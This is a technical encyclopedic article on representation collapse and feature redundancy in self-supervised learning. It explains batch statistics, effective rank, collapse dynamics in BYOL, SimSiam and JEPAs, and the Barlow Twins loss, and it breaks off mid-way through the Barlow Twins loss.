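# Representation collapse and feature redundancy in self-supervised learning: Barlow Twins, VICReg and related decorrelation objectives

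## What are collapse and redundancy in a learned representation?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on data without human labels. Much of the research concerns images. A program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph and trains a network to give both copies nearly the same output. If this works, the output reflects what the copies share, such as the object in the picture, rather than what differs between them, such as the framing or colour balance. Other programs can then use the output to classify images with far fewer labels than they would otherwise need.

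A network that gives the same output for every photograph is useless, yet it meets the training goal perfectly because its outputs for two copies of a photograph always match. Researchers call this failure collapse. Redundancy is a less obvious failure in which outputs differ between photographs, but many of the numbers in each output repeat information already in the others. Barlow Twins and VICReg, two training methods from 2021, counter both failures with penalties on simple statistics of the outputs, mainly their variances and correlations.

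### The two-view set-up

Each training step uses a batch of inputs from the dataset. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) used 2,048 images per batch.

1. The program alters each input $x$ twice at random. The results are two *views* of the input, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and together they form a *positive pair*. In Barlow Twins the program always crops and resizes the image, and it adds flips, colour changes, conversion to grey, blur and solarisation with some probability.
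2. A large network, the *encoder* $f$, turns each view into a list of numbers, the *representation* $h = f(x)$. Zbontar and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, which outputs 2,048 numbers.
3. A network of only a few layers, the *projector* $g$, turns the representation into a second list, the *embedding* $z = g(h)$. In Barlow Twins it has three layers and outputs 8,192 numbers.
4. The program computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, from the embeddings of the whole batch. The part of the loss that pulls the two embeddings of a positive pair together is the *invariance term*.
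5. The program adjusts the weights of the encoder and the projector to lower the loss. The same weights process both views.

After training, practitioners throw the projector away and keep the encoder.

That looks odd, since the loss acts directly on the projector's output and only indirectly on the encoder's. The case for it rests on the *linear probe*, the usual measure of quality in this field. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the name "probe" to a linear classifier that learns to predict labels from a network's features without influencing the network. The probe learns $W$ and $b$ in $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which turns weighted sums of the features $h$ into class probabilities. Its accuracy measures how easily a weighted sum can extract the information in the features, not how much information they hold. A later layer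 can never hold more information about the input than an earlier one, yet in a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block.

In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) tested linear classifiers on both sides of the projector in their method SimCLR, which also pushes the embeddings of different images apart. The classifiers were more than ten percentage points more accurate on the representation, before the projector, than on the embedding, after it. They attribute this gap to the loss, which rewards embeddings that stay the same when an object's colour or orientation changes, so the projector can remove information that a later task may need. To check this, they added random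 rotations to the training views and then trained a small network to predict the rotation. Its accuracy was 67.6% from the representation and 25.6% from the embedding, compared with 25% for guessing. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, measured gaps of up to about 30 percentage points on ImageNet for several self-supervised methods. They also found that the encoder's output is not always the best layer to use. In artificial 3D scenes, the encoder's fourth block was best for predicting an object's rotation and its third block was best for predicting the spotlight's hue.

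### Statistics of a batch

Barlow Twins and VICReg compute their penalties from *batch statistics*: means, variances and covariances over the samples of one training step. How the program fills the batch therefore matters. The usual assumption is that the samples are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every sample comes from the same source with the same probabilities; independent means that knowing one sample gives no information about the next. Shuffling a photo collection and taking the first 2,048 pictures comes close to this. Taking 2,048 successive frames of a video does not, because each frame nearly repeats the one before. With i.i.d. samples, the average over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole source, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. (The two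 views of one photograph depend on each other by design. The assumption concerns different photographs.)

Let $z_{b,i}$ be the number in dimension $i$ of the embedding of sample $b$. "Feature" is another word for such a dimension. The *mean* of a dimension is its average over the batch, and its *variance* is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} z_{b,i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}(z_{b,i}-\mu_i)^2 .$$

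A variance of zero means that the dimension has the same value for every sample. The *covariance* of two dimensions is the average product of their deviations:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}(z_{b,i}-\mu_i)(z_{b,j}-\mu_j).$$

The covariance of two dimensions is positive when they tend to be above their means together, and negative when one tends to be above its mean while the other is below. The *covariance matrix* $C$ contains the covariance of every pair, with the variances on its diagonal. Many statistics programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing covariance, which makes little difference in a large batch. *Correlation* is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, $C_{ij}/\sqrt{C_{ii}C_{jj}}$. It is undefined if either dimension is constant, because the formula then divides by zero. *Decorrelation* means driving the covariance or correlation between different dimensions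 to zero.

A cloud of points can vary along every coordinate axis and still be flat in a slanted direction. We can detect such directions from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $C$. A direction $v$ is an eigenvector of $C$ with *eigenvalue* $\lambda$ if $Cv = \lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is then the variance of the samples along $v$. The eigenvalues are never negative, and their sum equals the sum of the variances of the individual dimensions. If an eigenvalue is zero, the samples do not vary at all along its eigenvector.

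### Four samples, two features

Suppose a batch has four samples and the embedding has two dimensions.

In *complete collapse*, every input receives the same embedding. If all four embeddings are the point (3, 5), for example, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is every entry of the covariance matrix. A penalty only on the covariance between the two features would already be at its minimum, which is why VICReg has a separate variance term.

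Now let the second feature copy the first, so that the embeddings are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both means are 0. Both variances are $(1+1+1+1)/4 = 1$, and the covariance comes from the same sum, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $C$ by the direction (1, 1) gives (2, 2), an eigenvalue of 2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), an eigenvalue of 0, so the points lie on a line. This is *dimensional collapse*, where embeddings differ between inputs but vary along only a few of the available directions. It is also the simplest case of *redundancy*, where a dimension carries information that other dimensions already carry.

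In the third batch the embeddings are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The means are again 0 and the variances 1, but the products of the deviations are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity matrix, and both eigenvalues are 1. Each feature on its own looks the same as in the batch with the copied feature, so the two batches differ only in their covariance.

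*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes dimensional collapse as redundancy between the dimensions, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But a representation can be collapsed without having correlated features, because correlation, unlike dimensional collapse, depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes of the copied-feature batch by 45 degrees, the points become $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, each twice. The covariance between the features is now zero and neither feature repeats the other, but the eigenvalues are still 2 and 0, so the points still vary along only one direction.

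### Counting the directions in use

In a real network eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so counting the non-zero ones (the ordinary rank of the matrix) is a poor test. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that varies smoothly. Take the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_Q$ of a matrix, which for a covariance matrix are the same as its eigenvalues. Divide each by their sum, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

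$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

with $0 \log 0$ counting as 0. For the copied feature the shares are 1 and 0, the entropy is 0 and the effective rank is 1. For the four spread-out points the shares are one half each, the entropy is $\log 2$ and the effective rank is 2. Under complete collapse the covariance matrix is all zeros, and the measure has no value.

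Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It is useful for cases between these extremes. For example, if two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The ordinary rank is 2, but the effective rank is about 1.22 because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

Effective rank also depends on which matrix the formula is applied to. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the matrix of embeddings, with one row per sample, rather than to its covariance. If the means are zero, the singular values of that matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, which makes the shares more even. The two features with correlation 0.9 then have an effective rank of about 1.62. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable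 only if the papers used the same matrix.

Garrido and colleagues tested whether a higher effective rank means a better network, using 110 networks from five methods. Among networks trained with the same method, accuracy on later tasks generally rose with the effective rank of the embeddings. On a dataset of car models, however, the best VICReg network was not the one with the highest rank. They concluded that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise against using rank to compare different methods.

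### Collapse in trained networks

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "dimensional collapse" in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, where they deliberately produced both kinds of collapse. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using only the squared distance between the two embeddings of a positive pair as the loss. They made the embedding two-dimensional so that they could plot it. Every image mapped to the same point, and a linear probe reached 28.56% accuracy. This is above the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the probe uses the representation, which had not collapsed along with the embedding. When they rescaled each feature to variance 1 over the batch, the embeddings spread along a line and the probe reached 69.52%. They then applied *whitening*, a transformation that makes the covariance matrix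 the identity. The embeddings spread over the plane, and accuracy rose to 72.45%.

With 128 dimensions the gain from decorrelation was much larger:

| Treatment of the embedding | Probe accuracy | Average standard deviation | Average size of correlation | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Variance set to 1 | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Whitening | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

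The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Hua and colleagues tie complete collapse to vanishing variance and dimensional collapse to strong correlation, and the middle columns show both signs. In the last column, the worst network has the lowest loss, so monitoring the loss alone can be misleading.

Dimensional collapse can also arise unintentionally. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet in the standard way and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings. Some of the singular values had dropped to zero. This was surprising because a loss that pushes different images apart might be expected to use all the dimensions. *Learning to Compress* (2025) applies the same test to language models that condense long texts into a few vectors, and finds that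 one of two training losses causes markedly more collapse than the other.

### Where the idea comes from

Concern with redundancy predates self-supervised learning. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) asked why sensory pathways contain relays, where one set of nerve cells passes signals to the next. He discussed three answers and gave most space to the hypothesis that relays recode their input to reduce its redundancy while losing comparatively little information. The ideal result is a code with statistically independent components.

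Barlow took his definition of redundancy from information theory, where it is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Two nerve fibres that each fire half the time can carry two bits per time interval. If they always fire together, they carry one bit and the redundancy is one half, as with a copied feature. His definition covers more than correlation, because a single fibre that hardly ever fires also leaves capacity unused.

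Barlow (2001) partly retracted his 1961 hypothesis in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. The human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has around a billion neurons, which suggests that the cortex does not compress its input. Barlow concluded that he had been right to stress redundancy but wrong to stress economy, because an animal needs to know about regularities in its input. On this later view, the brain should make hidden regularities explicit rather than remove them. Barlow Twins takes its name and principle from the 1961 version.

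The two-network arrangement has a separate origin. Becker and Hinton (1992), in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, wanted to do without an external teacher. They had small network modules look at separate but related parts of an input and trained them to produce outputs that agree, on the assumption that the parts have a common cause in the world. Zbontar and colleagues write the objective from this line of work, IMAX, as

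$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IMAX}} = \log\big|C_{(Z^A - Z^B)}\big| - \log\big|C_{(Z^A + Z^B)}\big| ,$$

where $Z^A$ and $Z^B$ are the outputs of the two networks and the bars stand for the determinant, which for a covariance matrix is the product of the eigenvalues. The first term falls as the two outputs come to agree. The second falls as their sum varies more widely in every direction.

Shrinking the outputs does not lower the IMAX loss, as the case of a single output per network shows. Suppose both outputs contain a common signal with variance $s$, and each has independent noise with variance $\nu$. Their difference has variance $2\nu$ and their sum has variance $4s + 2\nu$, so the loss is $-\log(1 + 2s/\nu)$. Multiplying both outputs by a small constant shrinks $s$ and $\nu$ by the same factor, so the loss falls only if the ratio of signal to noise rises. If the signal and noise are Gaussian,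 IMAX maximises the information that the two outputs share. Zbontar and colleagues tried IMAX on ImageNet without success. Their own loss pushes the matrix of correlations between the two views' embeddings towards the identity.

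## Why does training push representations towards collapse?

The invariance term depends only on how far apart the embeddings of two views lie. In its simplest form it is the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of two views of one input. A squared distance cannot be negative, and an encoder with a constant output brings it to exactly zero, so complete collapse is a global minimum. Other minima exist. An encoder whose output depended only on the object in the picture, and not on the crop or the colours, would also reach zero. But nothing in the loss favours that encoder over the constant one, and gradient descent tends to move towards the constant one.

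### The path to collapse in a linear encoder

Take an encoder that only multiplies its input by a matrix, $z = Wx$, and let $S = \mathbb{E}[(x-x')(x-x')^\top]$ be the covariance of the difference between two views. The loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(x-x')\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(WSW^\top), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = 2WS .$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights follow $dW/dt = -2WS$, and therefore

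$$W(t) = W(0)\,\exp(-2St).$$

The matrix exponential acts on each eigenvector of $S$ separately. If $Sv = \lambda v$, then $W(t)v = e^{-2\lambda t}\,W(0)v$. The weights therefore shrink along every direction in which the views differ, and they shrink faster where the views differ more.

Suppose the difference between the views has variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. At $t = 2$, the first direction keeps $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of its weight, while the second keeps $e^{-0.04}$, or 96%. If the inputs vary equally in both directions and $W$ starts as the identity, the effective rank of the embeddings' covariance has fallen from 2 to about 1.003. The second direction does not fall to 1.8% until $t = 200$. Because dimensions vanish one after another, dimensional collapse happens long before complete collapse.

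This solution does not depend on the covariance of the inputs. Even a direction that perfectly separates cats from dogs loses its weight if cropping slightly changes the input along it. Only directions along which the two views always agree keep their weight, and in video such a direction may represent an unchanging background.

Real encoders are not linear, but Hua and colleagues still found a persistent tendency to collapse when they varied their CIFAR-10 experiment. They had rescaled each feature to variance 1 using batch normalisation, a standard network layer that normally also has a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero and a scale that the network learns. With $\epsilon$, a feature of variance $v$ leaves the layer with variance $v/(v+\epsilon)$, which still shrinks as $v$ shrinks. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 cut the probe's accuracy from 71% to 34.47%, about the level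 without any rescaling. Allowing a learned scale cut it to 10.00%, the level of guessing. Hua and colleagues explain these losses by the fact that either part lets the network shrink its output again. They also point out that the gradient is almost zero once all embeddings coincide, so training can do little to undo the collapse.

Partial decorrelation also solved only part of the problem. Whitening needs more samples than features, so Hua and colleagues whitened the features in groups, which doesn't remove correlations between groups. Randomly reassigning features to groups, instead of keeping the groups fixed, raised accuracy from 86.32% to 89.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.49% to 62.95% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet the method reached 65.18% after 200 passes through the data, a few points below the best contrastive methods in their comparison.

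### Two causes of dimensional collapse in contrastive learning

The repulsion between different inputs in contrastive methods such as SimCLR rules out complete collapse. To explain why SimCLR's embeddings still lose dimensions, Jing and colleagues analysed the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2/2} + e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2/2}} ,$$

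which is low when each embedding is much closer to its partner $z_i'$ than to the embeddings $z_j$ of other inputs. For a single linear layer, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1 .$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_0$, which comes from the repulsion, is a weighted covariance of the differences between inputs, and $\hat\Sigma_1$, which corresponds to $S$ above, is a weighted covariance of the differences between views. If $X$ stays fixed, $W(t) = W(0)\exp(Xt)$. $W$ then grows along directions where inputs differ more than views, and shrinks to zero along directions where views differ more than inputs. The first cause of collapse is therefore augmentation (random alteration of the input) that is stronger than the variation in the data.

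Jing and colleagues checked this with a 16-by-16 weight matrix and inputs that vary equally in all directions. They added noise to eight of the sixteen input dimensions to create the second view. With strong noise, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished. Treating $X$ as fixed is a simplification, though, because the weights inside $\hat\Sigma_0$ and $\hat\Sigma_1$ depend on distances between embeddings and so change during training.

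The second cause needs no strong augmentation, only a second layer. Let $z = W_2W_1x$ and suppose that $X$ is positive definite, so that every direction would grow in a single-layer network. Jing and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the singular values, the two matrices align: each output direction of the first layer comes to match one input direction of the second. After that, each matched pair of singular values grows according to

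$$\dot\sigma_1 = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,(v^\top X v), \qquad \dot\sigma_2 = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,(v^\top X v),$$

where $v$ is the corresponding input direction. A direction's growth now depends on its own size. Compare two directions with the same $v^\top X v$, one starting with both singular values at 1 and the other with both at 0.1. In proportion to its size, the first grows a hundred times faster. In a single layer both would grow at the same proportional rate, and their ratio would stay at ten to one. Strictly, the weak directions in the two-layer network do not shrink. They fall so far behind that the embeddings vary almost entirely along the strong ones.

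Jing and colleagues tested their theory on ImageNet by varying the projector. If adjacent layers align and drift towards low rank during training, as the theory predicts, a fixed, diagonal, low-rank matrix should work as well as a learned linear projector. It did slightly better, with a probe accuracy of 62.7% against 61.1%. With no projector, the representation itself lost dimensions and accuracy fell to 51.5%. A two-layer non-linear projector reached 66.5%, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why it prevents collapse.

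A collapsed layer does not necessarily mean that the weights before it have low rank. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that a collapsed spectrum at one layer, with almost no variance in some directions, can have several causes. If a layer's features vary strongly in one direction and weakly in another, and the next layer relies mostly on the weak direction, the output will look collapsed even though both weight matrices have full rank.

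### How BYOL and SimSiam avoid collapse

Two well-known methods have neither repulsion nor a penalty on variance or correlation. BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced, grew out of an odd observation. They took a network with random weights, froze it, and trained a second network to predict its outputs. A linear probe on the random network was 1.4% accurate on ImageNet. On the network trained to imitate it, the probe was 18.8% accurate. A frozen target cannot collapse, and predicting it evidently improves on it, so Grill and colleagues let the target improve as well:

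1. The *online network* consists of an encoder, a projector and a further small network, the *predictor*. It receives one view.
2. The *target network* has an encoder and a projector but no predictor. It receives the other view.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the online network's prediction and the target's embedding, after scaling both to length 1. A *stop-gradient* treats the target's embedding as a constant, so this loss changes only the online weights $\theta$.
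4. After each step, the target weights $\xi$ move a little towards the online weights: $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$, with $\tau$ close to 1. This makes the target an exponential moving average of the online network, or a slow-moving teacher.

With this arrangement and a ResNet-50, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A constant output would still minimise the loss, but training did not produce one.

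Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, then removed the moving average. In their method, SimSiam, both views pass through the same encoder and projector. One side also passes through a predictor, and the other side has a stop-gradient. Removing parts of either method gives a picture of what matters:

| Method | Change | Probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
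| BYOL | None | 72.5% |
| BYOL | Target stays at its random initial weights | 18.8% |
| BYOL | Target copies the online network at every step | 0.3% |
| BYOL | Same, but the predictor has a higher learning rate | 66.5% |
| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2% |
| SimSiam | None | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Predictor stays at its random initial weights | 1.5% |

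In these tests, Grill and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, while Chen and He trained for 100, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

Low accuracy alone does not prove collapse. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and the standard deviation of the outputs fell to zero, which shows that the network collapsed. With the random predictor the loss stayed high, so that network failed to train but did not collapse. The network without the stop-gradient collapsed despite keeping the same batch normalisation layers, which some had credited with preventing collapse. When Chen and He instead removed all normalisation from the projector and predictor, accuracy dropped to 34.6% but the outputs did not collapse.

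Without the predictor, the stop-gradient does not prevent SimSiam from collapsing. The loss has two halves, and each view is the target in one of them. With no predictor to distinguish the two sides, the gradients of the halves add up to half the gradient of the ordinary invariance term, so training still moves towards collapse, but at half the speed.

### Why the predictor helps

Grill and colleagues offered an explanation that assumes the predictor is always optimal. Its remaining error is then the variance of the target embedding given the online embedding. Discarding information from the online embedding can never reduce that variance, so making the online network constant would not lower the error. Making the target constant would, but the stop-gradient prevents gradients from updating the target network. The higher learning rate in the table fits this explanation because it keeps the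 predictor closer to its optimum.

A perfect predictor turns out not to be ideal, however. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, computed the best linear predictor by regression at every step and got about 41% on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs. A linear predictor that learned by gradient descent reached 74–75%. Their theory offers a reason. They modelled encoder and predictor as single matrices and assumed that the inputs vary equally in all directions, that views add noise of variance $\nu$ in each, and that the predictor is symmetric. In this model the predictor's eigenvectors come to line up with those of the embeddings' covariance. Each direction then follows its own pair of equations, which without a moving average are

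$$\dot p = \alpha s\,[1-(1+\nu)p] - \eta p, \qquad \dot s = 2ps\,[1-(1+\nu)p] - 2\eta s .$$

Here $s$ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction, $p$ is the factor by which the predictor multiplies it, $\alpha$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\eta$ is the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. If $\alpha$ is very large, the predictor learns much faster than the encoder, so $p$ reaches its final value before $s$ has grown much.

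The point $p = s = 0$ is still a fixed point, so collapse remains possible, depending on the initial values. Weight decay makes $s$ proportional to $p^2$ over time, and the predictor then follows $\dot p = p^2[1-(1+\nu)p] - \eta p$. With $\nu = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this equation has fixed points at 0, 0.117 and 0.683. A direction converges to 0.683 if its $p$ starts above 0.117 and decays to 0 if it starts below. If $\eta$ exceeds 0.2, every direction decays to 0.

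Tian and colleagues proved that without the stop-gradient, under a mild condition, $W$ goes to zero from any starting point. Without the predictor instead, and with no weight decay, the encoder's equation reduces to $\dot W = -WX'$, where $X'$ is the covariance that augmentation adds. This is the linear encoder's collapse equation again, at a slower rate.

In the model, the moving average also keeps the predictor aligned with the embeddings. While the encoder's weights grow, the target lags behind and sets a lower goal, which rises as the target catches up. On STL-10, a symmetric linear predictor reached 75.1% accuracy with the moving average and 36.6% without it. A predictor that didn't have to be symmetric reached 74.5% with it and 72.9% without, which may be why SimSiam works without the average. Tian and colleagues also tested setting the predictor directly from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues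 of the embeddings' correlation matrix instead of training it. This method, DirectPred, reached 72.4% on ImageNet, compared with 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a learned linear one.

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, started from DirectPred and found a close relation to explicit variance penalties. With a squared-distance loss, the embedding's component $\hat z$ along an eigenvector of the predictor changes as

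$$\frac{d\hat z}{dt} \propto p(1-p)\,\hat z ,$$

where $p$ is again the predictor's eigenvalue, which DirectPred ties to the variance in that direction. If $p$ is below 1 the component grows, and if $p$ is above 1 it shrinks. Every direction is drawn towards the same variance, although no term in the loss mentions variance. VICReg does with an explicit term what happens here by way of the predictor, and its authors also added their penalties to BYOL and SimSiam. Without the stop-gradient the factor becomes $-(1-p)^2$, which is never positive, and the components decay.

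Most practical versions of BYOL and SimSiam use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embeddings. This leaves the variances with no fixed target value, but they still converge to a common one. In a ResNet-18 with DirectPred, Halvagal and colleagues found that the eigenvalues changed much as the theory predicts. With BYOL's usual non-linear predictor, the eigenvalues matched the theory under cosine similarity but not under squared distance, where they stayed widely spread.

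The factor $p$ in front of $(1-p)$ also slows learning in weak directions. Halvagal and colleagues designed a loss, IsoLoss, that removes this factor. On CIFAR-10, IsoLoss reached 91.5% accuracy with or without a moving average, whereas DirectPred fell from 92.0% to 12.1% without one. On CIFAR-100, however, IsoLoss fell from 69.0% to 64.3% without the moving average.

*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) splits the gradient into a part common to all samples and a remainder. SimSiam's predictor contributes a common part that points away from the centre of the embeddings, which keeps them from gathering there. In a mirrored version of SimSiam that collapses, the common part points towards the centre. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) leaves out the encoder and tracks only the embeddings. Even in this model, a stop-gradient together with a shared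 projection head allows solutions in which classes stay apart.

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between fitting the network to a fixed target for each image and updating the targets. That may describe the procedure well, but it cannot fully explain how SimSiam avoids collapse, because a constant network with constant targets solves both problems perfectly. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved a conjecture of Grill and colleagues that the stop-gradient and moving-average procedures do not, in general, minimise any smooth function. They also proved that minimising the original objective directly always leads to collapse in the linear case, even without the extra assumptions of Tian and colleagues, and that the two procedures generally avoid collapse if they converge.

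Ponce and colleagues ran both procedures for 300,000 steps on video, using the code of V-JEPA, a model that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip. Accuracy improved for part of the training, but the weights did not appear to settle in either run. The theorem applies only if they settle, so it does not yet explain why such models avoid collapse in practice.

### Drive and decay in predictive architectures

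V-JEPA belongs to a family that extends BYOL's design, the *joint-embedding predictive architectures* or JEPAs. A JEPA predicts the embedding of one part or moment of the data from that of another, usually with a stop-gradient and a moving-average target. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, asked what decides, early in training, whether a JEPA escapes from collapse. Their model has a linear encoder $W$ that receives a masked input, a target encoder $W_a$ that receives the full input, and a linear predictor $W_p$:

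$$\dot W = \underbrace{W_p^\top \bar M\, W_a \Sigma_{X1}}_{\text{drive}} \;-\; \underbrace{W_p^\top W_p\, W\, \Sigma_{11}}_{\text{decay}}, \qquad \dot W_a = \beta\,(W - W_a).$$

$\Sigma_{11}$ is the covariance of the masked input, $\Sigma_{X1}$ is the covariance between full and masked input, $\bar M$ is the average mask on the target's features, and $\beta$ is the speed at which the target follows the encoder. They then examined small departures from the collapsed state $W = W_a = 0$. If the matrices involved share eigenvectors, the problem splits into separate directions, each with a drive $\gamma$ and a decay $\sigma$, and a small departure grows or shrinks at a rate $r$ that solves

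$$r^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\,r + \beta\sigma\,(1-\gamma/\sigma) = 0 .$$

This equation has a positive solution exactly when $\gamma/\sigma > 1$. A direction escapes from collapse if drive exceeds decay.

That condition does not depend on the speed $\beta$, so in this model the moving average affects only the rate of change. For example, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, a direction grows at a rate of 0.41 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.0098 if $\beta = 0.01$.

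The size of the predictor does matter. Doubling $W_p$ doubles the drive and quadruples the decay, so large initial predictor weights favour collapse. In the model of Tian and colleagues, too small a predictor also causes collapse. Weight decay accounts for this because it adds $\eta$ to the decay, so a direction escapes only if $\gamma > \sigma + \eta$. In the earlier example, the drive is $p$ and the decay is $1.25p^2$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the encoder grows when $p$ lies between 0.117 and 0.683, the resting points found above.

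The theory also predicts an upper limit on the rank of the part of $W$ that grows, set by the directions with a ratio above 1. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this limit in 810 training runs of JEPAs with linear encoders on three tabular datasets, varying the predictor's initial scale and the share of the input that stayed visible. The predicted limit correlated with the effective rank of the trained embeddings at 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third, where several leading directions were almost equally strong and therefore hard to tell apart. With most of the input visible, increasing the predictor's initial weights from small to large cut the average effective rank from 16.3 to 5.9. The training loss also fell, from 0.098 to 0.031, so here too the worse networks had the lower loss.

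The threshold of 1 is less informative for networks with transformer encoders. In one group of such runs, the ratio was below 0.55 for three quarters of the directions, yet the effective rank rose from about 8 to 17. This does not refute the theory, since a few directions above 1 would be enough to escape collapse, but it shows that a typical ratio below 1 does not prove collapse is coming.

The evidence on images comes from a new predictor rather than from measured ratios. De Melo Costa and colleagues built ResidualPred, a transformer predictor that starts close to the identity, so its initial size cannot make decay dominate. In I-JEPA, the image version of the architecture, ResidualPred raised probe accuracy from 64.6% to 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.1% to 42.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they froze ResidualPred at its initial weights, the representation collapsed, so a good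 initialization was not enough by itself.

Explicit penalties have a place in the same model, where they weaken the decay and so lower the ratio that a direction needs to escape. De Melo Costa and colleagues derived this for VICReg's variance term and for SIGReg, a regulariser that pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian by testing random one-dimensional projections. They then compared SIGReg with ResidualPred in short training runs on the full ImageNet:

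| Model | Probe accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2% | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| With ResidualPred | 31.7% | 189 |
| With both | 32.2% | 207 |

These runs lasted 30 passes at reduced resolution, and ResidualPred's lead over the standard predictor narrowed with 90 passes. SIGReg and ResidualPred produced nearly the same effective rank but differed by 2.5 points in accuracy.

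## How does Barlow Twins reduce redundancy?

Barlow Twins uses a loss that a constant output does not minimise, and it needs no predictor, stop-gradient or moving average. A constant output does minimise the losses of BYOL, SimSiam and the JEPAs, which avoid collapse through the way they train.

### The loss

For each batch of $n$ inputs, the program does the following:

1. It computes the embeddings of both views, $z^A_{b,i}$ and $z^B_{b,i}$, for every sample $b$ and dimension $i$.
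2. It standardises each dimension over the batch, separately for each view, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The results, $\hat z^A$ and $\hat z^B$, have mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.
3. It computes the *cross-correlation matrix*, which compares dimension $i$ of one view with dimension $j$ of the other:

$$\mathcal{C}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \hat z^A_{b,i}\,\hat z^B_{b,j} .$$

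4. It computes the loss from this matrix:

$$\mathcal{L} = D + \lambda R, \qquad D = \sum_i (1-\mathcal{C}_{ii})^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\neq j} \mathcal{C}_{ij}^2 .$$

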